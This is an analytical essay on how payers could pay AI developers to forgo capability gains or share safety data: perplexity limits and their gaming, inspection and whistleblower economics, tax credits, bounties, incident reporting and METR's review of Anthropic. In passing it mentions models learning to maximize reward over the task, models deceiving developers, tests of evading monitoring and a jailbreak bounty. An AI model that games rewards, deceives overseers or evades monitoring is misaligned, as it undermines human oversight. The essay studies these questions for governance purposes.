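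Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Researchers take a text the model has never seen and record the probability p that it gave to each token that actually came next. Over N tokens:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N

A lower score is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's test, meaning it typically gave the right token a probability of 37%. GPT-4 scored about 0.91 (40%). A recent model that scored about 0.76 (47%) began to solve open problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects further new abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, though he doesn't know what they will be.

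Small differences in the score correspond to large differences in ability, and the score has recently been improving faster. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, find that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February.

Suppose a payer offers $100 million for each 0.01 of improvement that a developer forgoes, and the developer makes no progress for six months. On the older trend it would have improved by 0.011, so the payer owes $110 million. On the newer trend it would have improved by 0.078, so the payer owes $780 million. The two sides would have to agree in advance on which trend is the baseline, but the payer would prefer the older one and the developer the newer one.

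Kaplan's reply of December 4 welcomes OpenAI's openness but raises three objections to perplexity as a limit. It ignores reinforcement learning, companies can game it, and a limit on it would push them towards the training it ignores. He supports the first with scores from an index that Anthropic uses internally to combine many capability tests. The figures for OpenAI's models come from IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*:

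| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. A developer paid for staying above 0.89 could have gone from GPT-4o to o3, gained 22 points and still collected the full payment. That developer has the same incentive as the building contractor in Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory, who neglects whatever the owner can't measure. Here the neglect could be dangerous, because badly designed rewards in reinforcement learning can teach a model to maximize its score instead of doing the task.

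The measure is also easy to distort. Larsen and colleagues point out that a model that never writes the letter Z could be extremely capable and still have infinite perplexity, because it gives some correct tokens a probability of zero. Anyone would notice that trick, but much smaller distortions matter. If a model gave one token in every hundred a tenth of the probability it should have, its log-perplexity would rise by 0.023, which is as much as OpenAI gained in a typical year before 2026. Auditors would need to read the training code and data to rule out such distortions. Sometimes they might not be able to say what counts as cheating, for example when a company changes how it divides text into tokens.

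Perplexity scores from different companies are not directly comparable, as Microsoft's AI chief told PYMNTS in *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. OpenAI measured its models on its own private code, so outsiders can't repeat the test. Larsen and colleagues think an independent body could fairly easily build a shared test. They support the proposal overall because they think an imperfect limit would still slow development and companies could amend it later. They are more worried that researchers would keep finding better methods while the limit held. A company could use these unused methods to catch up quickly once the limit ended, and the methods could leak to rivals in the meantime.

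Any unit of capability has a similar problem. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, a forum post on benchmarks, argues that tests can rank models but can't measure how much better one is than another. A payer would need to know that to set a price per point. Paying a fixed sum for each month in which no model crosses an agreed line avoids the problem, because the payer then only needs to know whether a model has crossed it.

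People also disagree about where the line should be. Kaplan prefers to combine several checks, including scores after all training is complete, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and auditors based inside the company. A payer could require a developer to pass all of them, so that distorting one measure would not be enough. But each added check makes it more likely that an honest developer will wrongly fail at least one.

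### How long monitoring can be relied on

A check that works when the contract begins may fail a year later, because the developer's computing power keeps growing. Suppose a forbidden training run would take four months on the chips a developer has today, and its computing power doubles every six months. The run would take two months after six months of growth, and one month after a year. Inspectors who visit every three months and see only what is running at the time would always catch the four-month run, but would miss the one-month run two times out of three.

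Gan's paper models a version of this problem for two countries that agree to pause. The follower is six months behind the leader and at first gets 81% of its progress by learning from the leader. If the leader stops, there is less and less left to learn, so the follower needs 12 months to catch up instead of six. While both pause, the gap between their models stays the same, but their chip stocks grow. A follower that cheats after a year of the pause needs only 8.61 months to catch up, and one that cheats after two years needs 5.74.

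The leader can respond to cheating only if it detects it before the follower catches up. Gan assigns each country a value for each outcome: 2.5 if both comply, 1.0 if both race and 3.2 for a country that cheats and gets away with it. If the cheating is caught in time, both countries race. With a 32% chance of being caught, cheating is worth 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, which is about 2.5, the same as complying. The inspectors therefore need at least a 32% chance of finding a breach before the follower catches up, and the less time they have, the faster they must work. Monitoring that would produce an average of m findings a month when there is a breach costs each country 27 × m.

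| Month of the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Longest average time inspectors may take to find a breach | Value of complying, after paying for inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 31 months | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 27 months | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 22 months | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 19 months | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 15 months | 0.70 |

Once complying is worth less than the 1.0 that each country gets from racing, neither will pay for the inspection. In the example, that happens after 18.9 months, when the time to catch up falls below 6.89 months. Halving the cost of monitoring keeps the agreement going until month 31.8, and doubling it prevents the agreement from starting. The agreement ends sooner, in month 10.9, if the leader needs two months to restart its own program after an alarm, or if computing doubles every three months instead of six.

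Closely matched rivals have less time. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader but is six months behind, it catches up in 4.4 months, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so contracts between them would be closer to this case.

A 32% chance of detection is enough to make cheating unprofitable, but a country that cheats anyway succeeds 68% of the time. A payer that fears a catastrophe may want better odds. To limit a cheater's chance of success to 5% at the start of the pause, inspectors would have to detect a breach within four months on average. At Gan's price, that would cost 6.7, more than four times what either country gains from the agreement.

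Paying for compliance can lengthen the agreement. In one of Gan's variations, both countries do the same safety research during the pause, which raises the value of complying from 2.5 to 2.6 and extends the agreement to month 25.5. A payment worth 0.1 to each country would have the same effect if any country that cheated lost it. On these figures, a fairly small payment would add more than six months, because it makes cheating less tempting and gives each side more to spend on inspection.

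Gan chose the values himself and does not present them as estimates. When he uses the far higher risks of the AI Futures Project's scenario, the agreement works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race is so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to a breach, so its threat to restart isn't believable. The model also treats a country as having lost once its rival overtakes it, even if the leader would still reach the final goal first. A developer that has promised a payer not to train a model is also in a different position from a state watching an enemy. The time available falls regardless of those choices because the number of chips grows, so a long contract should schedule more frequent inspections as the developer's fleet grows, or limit the new chips it may use for research.

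### Who pays the inspectors

Any of these checks needs inspectors who investigate thoroughly and report what they find. The best recent example of outside access is METR's review of Anthropic. The company gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, its own estimates of progress and interviews with its researchers. METR published its conclusion in November, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

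A payer that cannot see the full evidence has to trust the reviewer. It could insist that its own staff read the evidence under a confidentiality agreement, but a payer that is a rival firm could hardly be allowed to do this. Several reviewers are harder to mislead or win over than one. The outside evaluators that Anthropic has agreed to host will come from more than one organization, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

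How reviewers are paid matters as much as what they can see. An auditor hired by the developer risks losing a client if it reports a breach. An auditor paid a flat fee by someone else has no reason to do more than the minimum. Paying auditors for each breach they find can also go wrong, as *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) shows.

Bova and colleagues model a market in which AI companies must hire private regulators, and governments pay those regulators extra. A regulator can spend money on good evaluators, or save the money and miss unsafe work. Companies see which it has done, and some behave safely only when the regulator has good evaluators. They compare a bounty for each unsafe company caught with a "vigilant incentive", a fee that the regulator loses if it misses unsafe work it should have found.

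Suppose good inspection costs a regulator $1 million and catches 80% of breaches, while poor inspection costs nothing and catches none. The bounty and the fee are each $5 million.

| | Good inspection | Poor inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Bounty, developer complies | −$1 million | $0 |
| Bounty, developer cheats | $3 million | $0 |
| Vigilant fee, developer complies | $4 million | $5 million |
| Vigilant fee, developer cheats | $3 million | $0 |

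If the developer complies only when inspection is good, a regulator paid a bounty for finding breaches loses $1 million by inspecting well, because there are no breaches to find. It therefore inspects badly, and the developer cheats. A regulator on the vigilant fee earns $4 million by inspecting well and nothing by inspecting badly, so it inspects well and the developer complies.

The weakness of the vigilant fee is that someone has to discover the breaches the regulator missed. A regulator that inspects poorly keeps its fee whenever the payer doesn't discover the breach. In this example, good inspection becomes the regulator's better choice only if the payer discovers more than 20% of missed breaches. Bova and colleagues accept that governments would themselves need to keep a strong ability to monitor AI companies. They also advise against very generous fees, because stricter inspection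 slows companies down even when the risk is low.

### Paying insiders to report a breach

Employees can report violations that an inspector missed. Since 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission has paid whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects when their tips lead to penalties of more than $1 million. It gave one person nearly $279 million in 2023. In 2025 Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner proposed similar rewards for people who report illegal exports of AI chips. A payer could offer whistleblowers a share of whatever a developer forfeits for breaking a contract to withhold a capability.

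The award would be large enough to interest people. If a developer forfeited $500 million, an award of 10% to 30% would be $50 million to $150 million, and even the lower figure is more than thirty times the average OpenAI employee's stock award in 2025. Bova's bounty leaves inspectors with no reason to invest, but this flaw mostly doesn't apply to insiders because they don't have to spend anything on looking.

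A large training run involves many people. If 20 employees know about a secret run and each has a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 64%. With 100 employees it is over 99%. Both figures are too high because colleagues have the same loyalties and managers and own stock in the same company, so whatever keeps one of them quiet is likely to keep others quiet.

Anthropic is now a listed company and described its training delay in its prospectus, so the existing American whistleblower scheme may already cover part of this. An employee who knew that the delay was fictitious could report a false statement to investors. That would not help a payer whose contract was private, or one dealing with an unlisted company.

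One objection is that a reward tied to the size of the penalty encourages people to wait. An employee who sees colleagues preparing a forbidden training run would earn nothing by stopping it early, but would earn a large reward by reporting it once it had started. A payer that wants to prevent the capability from being developed should therefore offer as much for evidence of preparations as for evidence of a finished model, and reduce the award for anyone who knew and delayed reporting it.

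Employees might also make false reports, out of greed or a grudge. Paying rewards only after inspectors confirm a breach removes most of the financial temptation, but an inspection could still halt an honest developer's work, and inspectors could wrongly confirm the accusation.

Rewarding employees who inform could also make the company more secretive. Managers who know that any employee might become rich by informing will tell fewer people what they are doing, and may leave out safety researchers. An employee who takes evidence out of the company may also expose trade secrets or model weights, and a foreign intelligence service could pose as the office that pays the rewards. A safer rule would have insiders tell inspectors where to look and forbid them to remove files.

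The objection to relying on insiders that will grow with time is that fewer of them may know about cheating. Hundreds of people may notice that a cluster the size of a small power station is missing from the schedule, but a handful could decide to run a weak test on a finished model and report the low score. Anthropic has begun to publish a measure of how much of its research AI does, because the share is rising. If AI agents did most of the work on such a test, the only people with anything to report might be those who ordered it.

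## Paying for safety data and checking what is shared

Inspectors who check whether a developer has withheld a capability read test results, incident logs and internal reports. A payer could also buy this material so that regulators and other developers learn about dangers that one company has found. The table lists the main ways to pay for the material or the research behind it.

| Instrument | Who receives the benefit | What it rewards | Main condition | Status in December 2026 |
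|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax credit for safety research | Developers | Spending on safety research | Publishing the findings | Proposed |
| Tax credit for buyers | Customers | Choosing certified AI systems | The system passes a safety certification | Proposed |
| Prizes and purchase guarantees | Whoever succeeds | A finished result | The result meets a specification | Small contests have run, large ones are proposals |
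| AI Safety Fund | Independent researchers | Planned research | Winning a grant | Operating |
| Bug bounties | Outside testers | Faults found in a model | The organizer accepts the report | Operating |
| Legal protection | Whoever reports an incident | The report | Prompt reporting | Operating in aviation, mostly proposed for AI |

Only the tax credit for research would pay money to a developer, and no government has adopted it.

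### A tax credit for safety research

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Security Tax Incentive* proposes a credit worth 25% of what a developer spends on qualifying research. Axios (2025) reported in March that the group, which lobbies for AI safeguards, planned to press Republicans to add the credit to the 2025 budget bill. The law Congress passed in July did not include it.

To qualify for the credit, a developer would have to spend more on safety research than in the previous year and publish its findings, though it could redact details for security reasons. It would also have to keep a public policy on how it handles dangerous capabilities. The Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) would run the credit, and it would expire after ten years.

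In *AI Security Tax Incentives*, Haykel gives the example of a developer that earns $1 billion before tax and spends $40 million on qualifying research. Haykel describes a quarter of that spending, $10 million, as income the developer needn't pay tax on. At the 21% federal rate on company profits, that exemption would save the developer $2.1 million. An ordinary credit of that size would save it the full $10 million, because a credit comes straight off the tax bill.

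The example also applies the 25% to all of the developer's safety spending, not just the increase over the previous year. Suppose a developer spent $100 million on safety research last year. This year it can do more, or it can relabel other work as safety research. The table compares an ordinary credit on all qualifying spending with a credit on only the increase.

| What the developer does | Extra safety research | Credit on all spending | Credit on the increase |
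|---|---|---|---|
| Adds $40 million of safety research | $40 million | $35 million | $10 million |
| Adds $10 million and relabels $30 million | $10 million | $35 million | $10 million |
| Relabels $40 million and adds nothing | None | $35 million | $10 million |
| Adds $1 million | $1 million | $25.25 million | $0.25 million |

A credit on all spending is wasteful even when the developer is honest, because the developer collects more than $25 million for doing $1 million of extra research. Crediting only the increase costs much less, but the developer can still profit from relabelling. It could also spend $80 million one year and $120 million the next, and collect $10 million every second year without doing more research overall. Comparing each year with the average of the previous three would cut that to about $6.7 million.

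Fast growth is a bigger problem. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs more than quadrupled in the first nine months of 2026, and a developer growing nearly that fast would probably spend more on safety each year even without a credit. The share of the research budget spent on safety would be a better baseline, although the developer could also raise that share by relabelling.

Relabelling is easy because the qualifying research covers eight broad areas. One is "effective human-AI interaction paradigms", which could describe work on almost any chatbot. Some research also serves both safety and product development. Researchers developed training on human feedback partly to make models safer, and it helped turn them into products that people wanted to use.

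Arbel accepts that this is the most serious objection. He replies that developers already have every incentive to invest in capabilities, so an elaborate scheme to divert a modest subsidy would be irrational, especially given the damage to their reputations. That is a fair answer to the fear that developers would spend safety money on capabilities. But a developer could relabel work it was doing anyway without diverting any money or devising an elaborate scheme.

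Even if developers claimed it honestly, a tax credit for safety research might not shift the balance of their spending much. Bronwyn Hall and John Van Reenen concluded in a 2000 review that a dollar of research tax credit leads to roughly a dollar of extra research. Suppose a developer spends $2 billion on capabilities and $40 million on safety, a ratio of 50 to 1. If a dollar of credit adds a dollar of research, a 25% credit on all safety spending would raise it to about $53 million, and the ratio would fall to about 38 to 1.

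Arbel's precedent is the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, after which companies developed hundreds of drugs for rare diseases. The law also gave companies seven years without competition for each approved use, so the tax credit can't account for all of those drugs. Critics have long complained that companies define diseases narrowly to qualify, a form of relabelling.

A developer must also owe tax to use an ordinary credit. Anthropic made an operating loss in the third quarter of 2026, so the credit might have been worth nothing to it then. Haykel suggests making the credit refundable, so that the government pays any unused amount in cash, or letting developers sell it.

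#### Credits for buyers and clawbacks for failures

In *Racing to Safety*, Eyal-Cohen and Arbel propose two mechanisms in addition to the research credit. Customers would get a tax break for buying secure AI products, and the government would take tax benefits back from unsafe developers and spend the money on public safety work. The buyers' credit would also reach foreign developers, because they would have to pass the certification for their American customers to get it.

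A credit for using certified models could become expensive. Arbel mentions a credit of 10% of the price. If half of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue had qualified, the credit would have cost about $0.85 billion that quarter on that company's sales alone. Much of the money would have gone to customers who would have bought the same model anyway.

According to a summary, Arbel's 2025 draft, *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future*, would have the IRS require detailed safety documentation and build on its experience of checking research claims. Arbel also wants a body that attests to companies' safety achievements and publishes a ranking of them. Narotzki, a tax scholar who reviewed the draft, notes that tax officials may lack the expertise to judge claims about AI. Auditors can use documents to confirm that a company paid 50 researchers, but someone has to understand the researchers' work to decide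 whether it was about safety.

In the draft that Narotzki reviewed, the government would reclaim credits after a developer's system caused a significant safety failure. This discourages developers from sharing safety data, because a developer that had received $35 million in credits and found a failure that no outsider had noticed would lose the money by reporting it. To encourage reporting, a payer should reclaim the money when a developer conceals a failure and let a developer that reports promptly keep it.

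Arbel's cheapest idea is a presidential medal for perhaps three organizations a year, which would have to publish some of their safety practices or tools to receive it. He points to a workplace-safety program whose members have injury rates about half their industries' averages. But that program admits workplaces that are already unusually safe, so the figure is weak evidence that recognition improves safety. A medal is also unlikely to persuade companies to disclose their worst incidents.

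### Prizes, grants and bounties for outsiders

A payer can also buy safety research from people outside the developers. Delaney argues in *AI safety prizes* that a prize works best when nobody can predict who will succeed but anyone can verify a solution. He favors prizes for equipment that verifies how companies use their chips, because engineers can specify in detail what it must do. A payer could offer a prize for a prototype or make an advance market commitment, a promise to buy a set quantity of a product that doesn't yet exist if someone makes it to the agreed standard. In 2009 donors pledged $1.5 billion this way for vaccines against pneumococcal disease.

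Delaney doubts that anyone could write a precise enough specification for solving alignment. A panel of experts could judge entries instead, but researchers would then try to please the panel.

Prizes have a drawback for a payer who wants information shared, because competitors keep their early results and failures to themselves and repeat each other's work. Delaney suggests smaller interim prizes for partial results and promising failures, on condition that the winners share them. He also thinks donors whose investments are growing quickly gain by paying later. One commenter replied that competitors discount future money in the same way. If everyone can double their money in a year, a prize of £2 million next year motivates people no more than £1 million today.

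Grants pay for work before it is done. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, the fund has raised more than $10 million since October 2023 from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic alone takes in $10 million about every 80 minutes. The Forum is the frontier developers' industry body. The fund has made two rounds of grants for independent research, including outside evaluations of models. It does not require its corporate donors to share data, though independent evaluators would find that more useful than an ordinary-sized grant.

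Bug bounties pay outsiders for finding faults. They come from cybersecurity, where companies reward hackers who report flaws privately. Rethink Priorities' *AI Safety Bounties* (2023) describes an early attempt to apply the idea to a model's behavior. OpenAI invited people to submit problematic answers from ChatGPT, received 1,500 entries and gave 20 winners $500 each in credits for its services. It did not publish the entries. One researcher thought none of the entries had taught OpenAI anything important, and blamed the design of the contest.

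A bounty can leave the public knowing less, because someone who would have posted a model's failure online may instead sell it to the developer, which keeps it private. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for a single prompt that would get past a model's safeguards on a set of biology questions, and participants had to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Secrecy is sensible for instructions on making pathogens, but a developer also has reasons to keep embarrassing failures secret. Rethink Priorities preferred bounties run by an independent organization, with rewards of up to $1 million for showing that a model has passed a danger threshold. The organizer would publish every submission it judged safe to publish.

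Bounty hunters see a model's behavior only when they use it. Only the developer can sell data on how often the copies it runs internally misbehave and what its staff decided to ignore.

### What a price per report rewards

The simplest way to buy internal data is to pay a fixed sum for each report or dataset, but this has the multitask problem described earlier. At $100,000 a report, a developer whose model misbehaved in ten sessions on the same afternoon would earn $1 million by filing ten reports but only $100,000 by filing one good one. Paying more for serious incidents would encourage the developer to exaggerate. A flat annual fee for a complete log avoids both problems, but the payer then has to check that the log is complete.

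Suppose a developer has 400 incidents in a year and leaves 20 out of the data it shares. An auditor who picks 60 incidents at random from the company's internal records and checks whether the payer received them has a 96% chance of catching at least one omission. If the developer leaves out only its worst incident, the chance falls to 15%. Auditors should therefore examine every incident above a certain severity and sample the rest. They also need the automatic alerts from the developer's monitoring systems, because an incident that staff never logged can't appear in a sample of the log.

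Sellers can also choose which results to share, and medicine has good evidence of how far this can go. In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues compared the results of 74 antidepressant trials in the files of the US Food and Drug Administration with what journals had published. The agency considered 38 of the trials positive, and journals published 37 of those. Of the other 36, journals published three as negative and 11 in a way that made the drug look effective, and did not publish the remaining 22. Nearly every published trial therefore looked positive, although the agency considered only about half of the 74 trials positive.

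An AI developer can make an unsafe model look safe in an afternoon by running a safety test ten ways and selling only the best result. If the model has an independent 30% chance of passing each version, it has a 97% chance of passing at least one. A payer can prevent this by paying only if the developer registers the tests before running them and shares every result.

Payment may also slow reporting. A developer that expects a scheme to start in April has a reason to hold on to what it learns in January, and one that now publishes its safety tests for free might wait for an offer. The payer could reduce the fee for each week between the discovery and the report, and refuse to pay for the kinds of data the developer already published regularly. Delay does more harm when a finding is urgent, so a contract should never let a developer postpone warning people in danger while it negotiates a price.

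Setting the price is difficult too. The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that buyers can't know what information is worth until they have seen it, and by then they no longer need to buy it. An independent reviewer could read the data first and set a fee within limits agreed in advance. The developer would have to trust the reviewer not to pass the data on.

### Paying with confidentiality and legal protection

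People who report safety data may want something besides money. On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner flew into a mountain near Washington and killed all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same landing procedure and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but nobody warned TWA's pilots.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded with a scheme for reporting near misses. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which had no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports. NASA removes the names and publishes the lessons. A pilot who reports an accidental violation within ten days can also avoid a fine or suspension, as long as there was no crime or accident and the pilot has no other recent violation. Pilots, controllers and others have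 sent in more than two million reports.

The scheme avoids most of the faults of paying per report. Filing twice brings no extra protection, and the deadline discourages delay. But the reports can't show how common a problem is, because people choose what to report.

The FAA can offer leniency in exchange for safety reports because pilots fear its penalties. AI developers have much less to fear from regulators. California's 2025 law fines frontier developers up to $1 million per violation, which is little to a company with billions in quarterly revenue. Developers worry more about lawsuits, so a promise that nobody can use their reports against them in court would be a better incentive. American hospitals have had a similar protection since 2005. When they send reports of medical errors to approved safety organizations, the reports are generally confidential and plaintiffs can't demand them.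 Patients can still use their ordinary medical records in lawsuits.

That distinction answers much of the objection that legal protection would hide evidence from victims. An AI developer could shield its analysis of an incident, but a court could still obtain the underlying logs. Without the distinction, a developer could hide evidence of its worst failures by reporting them.

California already requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and to alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The state keeps the reports out of public records. Paying for these reports would gain nothing, since developers must file them anyway. But the law's definition of a critical safety incident mostly covers incidents that kill or injure people, along with some cases in which a model deceives its developer. A payer could add more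 by offering money or protection for reports of near misses that hurt nobody. Aviation learned much of what it knows about safety from near misses.

Recent designs for AI reporting draw on such systems. In 2025, Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim studied incident reporting in nine safety-critical fields and identified the choices designers face, such as whether reporters stay anonymous and whether reports go to a regulator or another body. The same year, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a standard form for reporting flaws in AI models and legal protection for outsiders who look for them in good faith. A coordinating center would pass each report to every developer it might concern. This matters because a trick that defeats one company's safeguards often works on others.

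### What METR could and couldn't show about Anthropic

Anyone who buys safety data has to check whether it is accurate, and METR's work at Anthropic in 2026 is the best test so far of how an outsider can do that. Neither paid the other. METR relies on donations and accepts no fees from developers, though they give it free access to their models, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. A foundation that funds METR is therefore already paying for safety data without paying a developer.

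METR's access and independence varied from project to project. In a pilot that began in February, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February argument about the risks of automating AI research and concluded that the evidence didn't adequately support it. The argument relied partly on a staff survey, which METR considered too small and too crude to show much about the overall risk.

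Anthropic's next risk report came out in August. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is a fairly light review of one chapter. For the same report, a separate METR team spent about 11 weeks studying how fast Anthropic's research was speeding up. In October, Anthropic also gave six METR employees offices and access to its internal systems, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

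| Project | What METR could see | Anthropic's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the misalignment chapter | The internal risk report only | Could veto or redact anything, but did neither |
| Study of research speed | Internal test scores, data on training, staff surveys and about 15 interviews | Could redact anything not already public |
| Employee-level access | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk staff see, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | No veto on findings about risk, and only narrow redactions that METR can dispute in public |

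The study of research speed found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Its main public evidence is an index of test scores that has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR ruled out growth in training computation as the cause. Its best guess is that about 80% of the speed-up comes from Anthropic using its own AI for research, according to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.)

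Because of Anthropic's redactions, readers have to take much of this on trust. METR wrote a report of about 100 pages, but the public version omits even the analysis of what might slow progress. METR could say that Anthropic had made cuts and whether its own conclusions depended on the removed material, which they did. Its only remedy was to publish a table of the kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

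#### The August report's "factor of 2"

The clearest result came from comparing Anthropic's public statements with its private writing. In its public August report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic had set a threshold at that factor, or two years of progress in one, and planned to have stronger security and monitoring by the time it got there.

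*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

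In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR also concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

The public sentence may have been literally true, since 1.97 is less than 2. A payer that had bought a statement of whether Anthropic had reached the threshold would have received a correct but misleading answer. It would have done better to buy the estimate itself, with its range of uncertainty. A contract could also require an inexpensive check, in which an auditor compares the internal and public versions of a report and lists every difference that changes the conclusion.

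Even wide access can mislead at first. METR said its understanding of what might slow Anthropic down changed several times as it received more detailed information. A payer that bought a single dataset would have had only the first understanding. Staff time may be as useful as documents. Anthropic gave METR frequent meetings with two researchers METR considered the company's best informed on the subject. A contract could specify a number of interviews as well as a list of files.

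The information was valuable because it surprised people. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. thezvi thinks the surprise was unwarranted, since the companies had been saying much the same thing. But outsiders had good reason to discount companies' claims about their own progress until someone independent had checked them.

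thezvi would like Congress to subpoena the full report. For a government, a subpoena is an alternative to payment that costs almost nothing, though it produces only what already exists. Anthropic might have written less down, or not invited METR at all, if it had expected one. A foundation has no subpoena and would have to pay or persuade.

Payment might be most useful for changing who does the checking. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, and both sought significant control over what those evaluators could publish, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA. Anthropic's terms for METR became more generous during negotiations, but its other evaluators have less access, and some need Anthropic's approval to publish. A contract could pay a developer to accept an evaluator the payer chooses, on the terms METR now has.

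### Information that raises the risk when it spreads

Payment would not remove every reason for redaction. A payer could compensate Anthropic for the commercial loss from publishing the details, but McCandlish also worried that publishing them might provide "a roadmap for others to go faster", as ETV Bharat reports. This kind of risk, which arises when true information spreads, is called an information hazard. If he is right, publishing the details would make everyone less safe, and the payer shouldn't want them published at any price. But the argument is also convenient for a company with secrets to protect, and outsiders can't test it without seeing what Anthropic removed.

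Sharing data can also be dangerous if it reveals how capable a developer is, even when it reveals no methods. Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager modelled what happens when competitors learn this about their rivals. In their model, each competitor trades safety against performance, and a disaster would hurt all of them. They compared a race in which nobody knows anyone's capability, one in which each side knows only its own, and one in which all capabilities are public. Public information can reduce the risk of disaster, because a leader that learns it is far ahead can be more careful. It can also increase the risk if competitors learn they are close and neglect safety to win. Which effect is larger depends partly on how much a small lead matters.

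*Racing to the Precipice*, the model behind the windfall clause, is the extreme case in which the smallest lead wins. The earlier example had two companies, for which losing was half as bad as a disaster. Changing what they know gives these results:

| What the companies know | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Neither knows its own capability or its rival's | 0% |
| Each knows only its own | 19% |
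| Both know both | 23% |

A company that knows neither its own capability nor its rival's has little reason to cut corners on safety. Giving up a tenth of its safety would raise its chance of winning from 50% to 55%, but each win would then carry a 10% risk of disaster. When each company knows only its own capability, a weak company takes risks because it can't win otherwise, and a strong one is careful. When both capabilities are public, the leader takes risks if the two companies are close enough. This happens 44% of the time, and the chance of disaster in those cases averages 52%.

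Publishing capability scores therefore adds about four percentage points of risk in this example. This modest effect comes from a model in which each company makes a single choice. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can watch and respond to each other over time, and they find it easier to hold back when outsiders report on their unreleased models. Openness about capabilities seems more dangerous when rivals are racing regardless, and more useful when they have agreed to slow down and need to check that the others are doing so.

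A payer can reduce the danger by choosing who receives the data. If several models share a fault, every developer should hear about it so that each can fix its own model. Scores for unreleased models could go to a government office or an evaluator, which would keep them private until release. Information about what caused a speed-up in research could go to a few reviewers with no stake in a rival, which is close to what Anthropic did with METR.

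Restricting access to the data lowers the price, because a developer loses less when its competitors never see what it sold. But it also means outsiders can't check the analysis for mistakes. The payer could catch some of those mistakes by paying two teams to analyze the same evidence and publish their conclusions without consulting each other.
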